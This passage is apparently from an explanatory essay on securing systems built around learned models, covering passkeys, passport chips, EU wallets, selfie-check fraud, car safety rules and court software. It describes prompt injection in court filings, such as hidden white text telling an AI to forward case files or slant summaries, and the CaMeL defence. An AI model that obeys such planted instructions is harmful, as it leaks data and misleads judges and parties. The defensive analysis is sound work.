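Supporters of certification see it as a minimum standard that keeps out weak products. Few banks could make 14 types of fake themselves to test a product, and in the DHS test only one document checker in seven met every threshold. The standard can also become stricter. In early 2018, FIDO's draft rules still allowed a product to accept almost half of the fakes of the type it detected worst. The limit for the remote face certificate is now 7 per cent, and FIDO added deepfake videos to the test in 2023.

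Critics reply that vendors can train their products on a published list of fakes, and fraudsters can use the same list to choose types that are not on it. Suppose a certified product accepts 2 per cent of each of the 14 listed types but 40 per cent of a new one. If fraudsters spread their attempts evenly over all 15 types, about 4.5 per cent succeed. If they find out that the new type works best and use only that, 40 per cent succeed, even though the product still performs as certified on the listed types.

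A certificate is good evidence that a product can stop people who use common fakes, who probably make up most of the fraudsters a bank meets. CEN's approach of rating the effort a successful attack takes is more informative about attackers who experiment, because the tester can experiment too. However, the result depends on the tester's skill, and a product may get a good rating because the laboratory missed an easy attack.

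Regulators have partly accepted that approval cannot be final. Under Regulation 155, a carmaker's security management certificate expires after three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the automated driving rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments. These could add a test with altered signs and false lidar echoes, provided that inspectors could vary the patterns from car to car.

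## Designs that put conventional security in place of the model or around it

A bank that doubts its liveness check can instead ask for evidence that doesn't depend on how a face looks, such as a cryptographic signature, or it can keep the check and limit the damage from its mistakes. Courts and carmakers mostly have only the second option, because a signature can't show that a legal argument is sound or that a road is empty.

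### How a passkey login works

A passkey authenticates a customer who already has an account. To set one up, the customer's phone creates a pair of keys for one website, sends the public key to the site and keeps the private key *k*. At each login the site sends a new random number *c*, called a challenge. The customer unlocks the phone with a PIN, fingerprint or face, and the phone replies, in simplified form, with

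σ = Sign(*k*, *d* ‖ *c*),

where *d* is the address of the site the browser is really connected to and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. The site checks σ with the public key it stored.

Because the signature covers *d*, a fake site with a similar address obtains nothing that the real site would accept. An attacker can't reuse a recorded reply, since the next challenge will be different, and a thief who copies the site's database gets only public keys. Deepfakes don't help a remote attacker, because no face or voice goes to the site. The phone's face unlock is a learned model, but a thief has to get hold of the phone before attacking it. Passkeys do not protect what happens after login, so malicious software on a customer's computer can still copy the token that keeps the customer logged in.

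### How many people use passkeys

The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May that 5 billion passkeys were in use, and 75 per cent of the people in its ten-country survey had enabled at least one. But passkeys accounted for a much smaller share of logins in data from the password manager Dashlane: 28 per cent at Google, 18 per cent at PayPal, 17 per cent at Amazon and 8 per cent at eBay (Muncaster, 2026). People who use a password manager probably adopt passkeys sooner than others, so the shares among the general public may be even lower.

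*Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (SC Media, 2026) reports that one in four major apps and services lacked passkeys in June. Even people who know about passkeys may still use passwords. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey in which 87 per cent of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43 per cent still logged in to work with passwords. Britain is now offering passkeys to the more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login, according to *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026).

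The best figures on the effects of passkeys come from companies in the FIDO Alliance, which pooled their data in October 2025. Passkey logins succeeded 93 per cent of the time and took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 63 per cent and 31.2 seconds for other methods. Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025) adds that login-related calls to help desks fell by up to 81 per cent. Its headline overstates the success rate, which is about one and a half times that of other methods. People with newer phones and more confidence are more likely to set up a passkey, so part of the difference may be due to who uses them. The figures also measure convenience, not how much fraud passkeys prevented.

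How well passkeys protect against phishing depends heavily on whether the old login still works. If an account accepts either a passkey or a password with a texted code, a phisher will ask for the password and the code. A customer who uses the passkey every day can still fall for this. Muncaster reported that few services require passkeys, though the Japanese internet company LY Corporation has set a deadline of spring 2027 for Yahoo Japan's users.

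### Signed passports and digital wallets

When a customer opens an account, a passkey cannot provide identity proofing because the bank has no earlier key to compare, but a passport chip can supply part of the evidence. The customer's phone reads the printed lines at the bottom of the passport's photo page to unlock the chip, then copies the chip's files, including the holder's details and portrait. The chip also holds a list of hashes, short numbers computed from each file, and the issuing country's signature on that list. The bank's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature and the certificate behind it. A forger who changed one letter of the name would change a hash and could not sign the new list.

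Anyone who has read a chip could copy those files, including the signature, to a blank one. Many passports therefore hold a private key that never leaves the chip. The chip uses this key to answer a fresh challenge, much as a phone does with a passkey.

Checking the chip stops the attacks that worked best in the DHS test of document checks, because an AI-edited card has no valid signature. The bank still compares a selfie with the signed portrait to check that the person holding the phone is the passport's owner, so attacks using masks, injected video and morphed photos remain possible.

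A digital wallet can remove the need for a selfie as well. A government checks a person's identity once, then issues a signed credential tied to a key in that person's phone. When a bank asks for a name and date of birth, the customer approves the request, and the wallet sends those details with the government's signature and a reply to the bank's challenge. The signature covers a separate hash for each detail, so the customer can reveal only some of them. A social network could learn that a user is over 16 without learning their name, though a 14-year-old might pass the check by using a parent's unlocked phone.

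Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* quotes Victor Mendez, the marketing chief of the identity company Verifyo, on the advantage of signed credentials: "The verifier checks a signature, not a face on a screen." Mendez concluded that this makes deepfakes irrelevant. He is right about the bank's check, but deepfakes still matter if the government relied on a video call or selfie when it issued the credential.

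### The EU wallet in December 2026

Each EU country has to offer at least one certified wallet by the end of 2026, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The deadline is 24 December, and nearly all will miss it. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 countries had delivered one by mid-September. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the company iGrant.io, covers 37 jurisdictions inside and outside the EU. In late October it listed three in production and eight in public pilots.

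On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported a Latvian official's view that almost no country would be on time. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The different counts are compatible, because people can use a country's app before it has every required function or a certificate. Denmark's app, for example, can already verify identity and age but isn't yet a full EU wallet.

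Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 (Hesse, 2026, *Digitale Brieftasche d-you*). In September, Leisegang (2026) reported in *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“* that the digital ministry still had security problems to solve and might postpone the launch if risks remained. A delay for that reason is a good sign, because a flaw in a national wallet would affect every bank that accepts it. Having several national wallets also creates practical work. At a Commission event in late 2025, participants ran 1,260 tests on wallets and services from 16 countries and found wide differences in readiness (Biometric Update, *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*).

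### Enrolment, lost phones and help desks

A wallet moves the hardest decision to the day the government issues it. Suppose the issuer and ten banks all use selfie checks that accept 1.7 per cent of attacks. A fraudster who attacks each bank once can expect to open 0.17 accounts. One who attacks the issuer once and uses the wallet at all ten banks can expect the same number. The wallet improves security only if the issuer's check is better than the ten it replaces. A state can afford a better check, such as seeing each applicant in person, more easily than ten banks can. It can also cancel a bad credential everywhere at once.

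Checking everyone's identity in person takes time. France's app had created 3.2 million digital identities, but only about 525,000 of their owners, or one in six, had completed the check at a town hall, according to Biometric Update's *France’s national digital ID scaling up after graduating from pilot*.

People also lose their phones. A passkey can sync to a new phone through the owner's Apple or Google account, and NIST accepted synced passkeys in its 2025 guidelines. The passkey is then only as safe as the recovery process for that account. A bank that restores access after a selfie is relying on the face model again, and attackers will claim to have lost their phones so that they face the selfie check instead of the passkey.

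Attackers can also bypass the cryptography by tricking a help desk, which doesn't require a deepfake or any skill in breaking ciphers. In a lawsuit filed in 2025, the American company Clorox alleged that an attacker had phoned a help desk run by its contractor Cognizant, asked for password resets and received them without proving who they were. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant disputed the claim, saying that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow range of help-desk work.

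Signatures also fail when a robber or an abusive partner forces someone to unlock a phone, or when a caller tricks a victim into approving a request. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official identity document. NIST's guidelines allow trained staff, called trusted referees, to help such applicants with other evidence. This process is slow and depends on judgement, but accepting only chips would exclude these applicants completely.

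### Keeping the selfie check and limiting its mistakes

Until most customers have a wallet, banks will continue to use selfies. They can make injection harder with attestation, in which secure hardware in the phone signs a statement that the bank's app is unmodified and running on a genuine device. In some designs, the camera also signs each picture. An attacker who cannot replace the picture may still hold a mask or a good screen in front of the real camera. This is still progress, because the bank has test results for masks and screens but perhaps none for injection. Attestation can shut out people with old phones, and a bank that lets them use a web browser instead gives attackers that route as well. Mendez observed that buyers usually ask whether a product has a liveness check but never whether it detects a virtual camera.

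A second factor helps if the same attack does not defeat both factors. If 7 per cent of fakes pass the selfie check and a fraudster can intercept 5 per cent of confirmation codes, only 0.35 per cent of attempts should pass both. But if the bank sends the code to a phone number the applicant has just typed in, the fraudster will receive it every time. The bank has to send the code to an address or number from an independent record. In the ABN AMRO fraud, letters to the victims' registered addresses might have alerted them before the man opened 47 accounts.

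Attempt limits help too, if they count tries across accounts.

### Separating petitions from the software that acts on them

Court software can avoid the simplest hidden instructions by reading the page as a picture. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* explains that the company's CoCounsel tool runs character recognition on Word and PDF files, so white text on a white page never reaches the model. Thomson Reuters sells the tool, but the principle is sound. Faint grey text may still get through, because recognition software can sometimes read text that a person would not notice. A court would do better to extract text from both the file and the picture, then log for the judge any words that appear only in the file. The log would also preserve the evidence that CNJ wants courts to keep.

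Neither method stops an instruction written in ordinary black type, but designers can limit what the model can do after reading it. The best-known design is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). Suppose a clerk asks an AI assistant to record the amount claimed in a new petition and send the claimant's lawyer a receipt.

1. A first language model sees the clerk's request but not the petition. It writes a short program with three steps, which extract the amount, record it and send the receipt to the address in the court's register.
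2. A second model reads the petition. It has no access to email or the case database, and it can return only what the program asks for, in this case a number.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps. It tracks where each piece of data came from and applies written rules, such as never sending case data to an address that appeared in a petition.

If the petition contains an instruction to forward the file elsewhere, that instruction fails because the first model fixed the steps before anything read the petition. This guarantee does not depend on either model being able to recognise an attack. The design resembles the parameterised queries that protect databases.

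On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of system without the defence. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. Some tasks, such as "do whatever this email asks", are hard to plan in advance. A court could probably accept a loss of seven percentage points for routine administration, where a clerk can finish any tasks the software could not.

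CaMeL helps less with summaries. The second model can still return the wrong amount or a one-sided account of the evidence, and Debenedetti and colleagues did not claim to prevent attacks that change only the text a user reads. In a court, that text may be the system's entire output. The design protects the court's email and database well, but it leaves the judge exposed to the argumentative comments that reversed a third of Jev's correct decisions.

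### Citations, reasons and appeals

Ordinary software can catch some false statements in that text. A program can extract each citation from a brief, look it up in an official database and compare quotations with the original word by word. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, has offered a free tool for looking up case citations since 2024. With a complete database, such a check would have exposed the invented references in Subramanian's tests, but it would not detect that a lawyer had misdescribed a real case.

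Courts have long protected against one-sided documents by letting each party read and answer what the other files. If a court also put the AI's summary in the case file, a party harmed by a manipulated summary could point out what was missing. That party knows the file well and has a strong incentive to check. This would take some time, but much less than having the judge check each summary alone.

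Written reasons let the losing party check a decision against the record. A judgment that never mentions the main defence is suspicious whatever caused the omission. On appeal, other judges review the case, though this adds little if they rely on a summary from the same model. Many people with small claims can't afford to appeal, and parties to arbitration have usually given up most of their right to do so. These safeguards are therefore weakest in small claims and arbitration, where supporters of automation most want to use it.

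### Written limits and safe stops for cars

A car can contain its model's errors in a similar way, with a simple program that checks each plan before it reaches the brakes and steering. The best-known rules for such a program come from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua defined the smallest safe gap behind another car as

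*v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*ₚ²/(2*B*),

or zero if that is negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the car behind and *v*ₚ the speed of the car in front. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers during its response time ρ if it is accelerating at its maximum rate *a*. The third is its stopping distance at the braking rate *b*, and the last is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes as hard as possible, at rate *B*.

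If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 29 metres. An engineer can prove that a car that keeps this distance and brakes in time will not hit the one in front, whatever the learned planner outputs.

The proof assumes that the measured distance is correct. If the real gap is 20 metres and a π-Jack-type attack adds 14, the program uses 34 metres and allows the car to continue. The limit therefore protects against a bad plan more than against a false sensor reading, and it needs a measurement that the attacker cannot change in the same way, such as one from radar.

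Running copies of the same model does not provide that independence, because all the copies would misread the same sticker in the same way. *Designing Secure AI-based Systems* (Schneider, Saha and colleagues, 2024) collects 16 guidelines for the architecture of systems that contain AI. One recommends running several identical AI components in parallel, which helps if one copy crashes or someone has tampered with it.

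An independent system also has to be able to intervene. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed how it classified her. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. In simulations that Volvo ran afterwards, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The crash did not involve an attack, but the factory braking would also have been unavailable if an attack had confused the classifier.

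Maps are cheaper than a second sensor, and a car can follow the lower of the speed limits on the sign and the map. This rule fails when the map is out of date, for instance if an attacker hides the sign for a temporary limit at roadworks that the map doesn't show. A false sign with a low limit will still slow the car down.

When the checks disagree, the usual last resort is a safe stop. This gives attackers an easy way to immobilise a car, as the traffic cones in San Francisco showed, but it is usually better than driving on. Even a sensible written rule, such as pulling over, can be dangerous if the car misperceives its situation. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the software had mistaken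 the collision for a side impact.

### When human review becomes a formality

Schneider and colleagues' first guideline is to provide a switch that lets the user review the AI's outputs as suggestions instead of having the system act on them. Reviewers can take steps that the model cannot. For example, a bank clerk can phone the customer or ask for another document, and a judge can order a lawyer to explain a strange paragraph. A reviewer who read only a summary, however, would not have seen the white gap that alerted Judge Spader in *Elliott*.

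Time is the main constraint on a judge's review. Brazil has about 18,000 judges and a backlog of roughly 4,400 cases for each of them. Spending half an hour on each file would take a judge 2,200 hours, more than a working year, even without hearings or new cases. Under that pressure, a judge will read only the summary and sign. The signature then adds little protection and may make the decision look safer than it is.

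Reviewers also become less alert when problems are rare. After many uneventful trips along the same route, the safety driver in Tempe had a television programme playing on a phone. A clerk who has approved 500 genuine applicants in a row will probably check the next one less carefully.

Airports partly address this problem by sometimes inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and counting how often screeners notice it. Banks could similarly mix known fakes into the review queue, and courts could give judges practice files in which a summary omits a key argument. If judges catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the court can estimate that they catch 75 per cent of such errors, which it currently cannot do. If they catch only two, the review provides little protection, and the court needs to give judges more time or restrict what the tool does.

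### Conventional systems under AI-assisted attack

Attacks on conventional software rose in autumn 2026. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of the breaches probably involved AI, though nobody has published an exact share.

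The NCSC also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. This supports conventional design, but many organisations do not apply the known defences, and AI reduces the time they have to catch up. No established practice yet stops nearly all attacks on learned models such as face matchers or summarisers.

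Conventional failures can also affect more people at once. In 2017 researchers found a fault in how certain chips generated keys, which made it feasible to compute the private key from the public one. Estonia had put those chips in about 750,000 identity cards. Fooling a face matcher lets in one fraudster at a time, but this fault could have exposed more than half the country's population. Estonia suspended the cards' certificates that November and let people update their cards online with keys of a different type, and no misuse is known.

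Estonia was able to repair every affected card because the fault had one cause and the update removed it. If P-256 is as weak as the December announcements suggest, websites will have to make a similar repair to most passkeys by having each user register a new one. Passports will be harder to fix because their chips can last ten years, and a government generally cannot change the signature on one without issuing a new passport.

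### Whether AI makes verified software cheaper

Software that is mathematically proven correct would avoid many of the bugs that attackers exploit, but proofs have been too expensive for most products. Verifying the seL4 kernel took roughly half a working day per line of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, argued that language models would change this by writing the proofs. The model can be unreliable because a small, conventional program checks each step and rejects any proof with a mistake. Someone who manipulated the model could waste computing time but could not get a false proof past a correct checker.

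Proofs have become easier to write. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. Two differences limit how far this carries over to software. Mathematicians already had an exact statement of the theorem, whereas a bank first has to decide what its app should do and specify it without gaps. Programmers also change products every few weeks, and each change may require a new proof. AI can help with both, but a person still has to read the specification and judge whether it describes the right behaviour.

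The most promising candidates for formal proof are small programs whose job is easy to state. They include the code that reads a passport chip, CaMeL's interpreter and the rule that keeps a car 29 metres behind the one in front. Attackers already look for bugs in this kind of code, and one proof would protect every copy for as long as its assumptions held. The face matcher and the sign reader would still lack a specification to be proved against.
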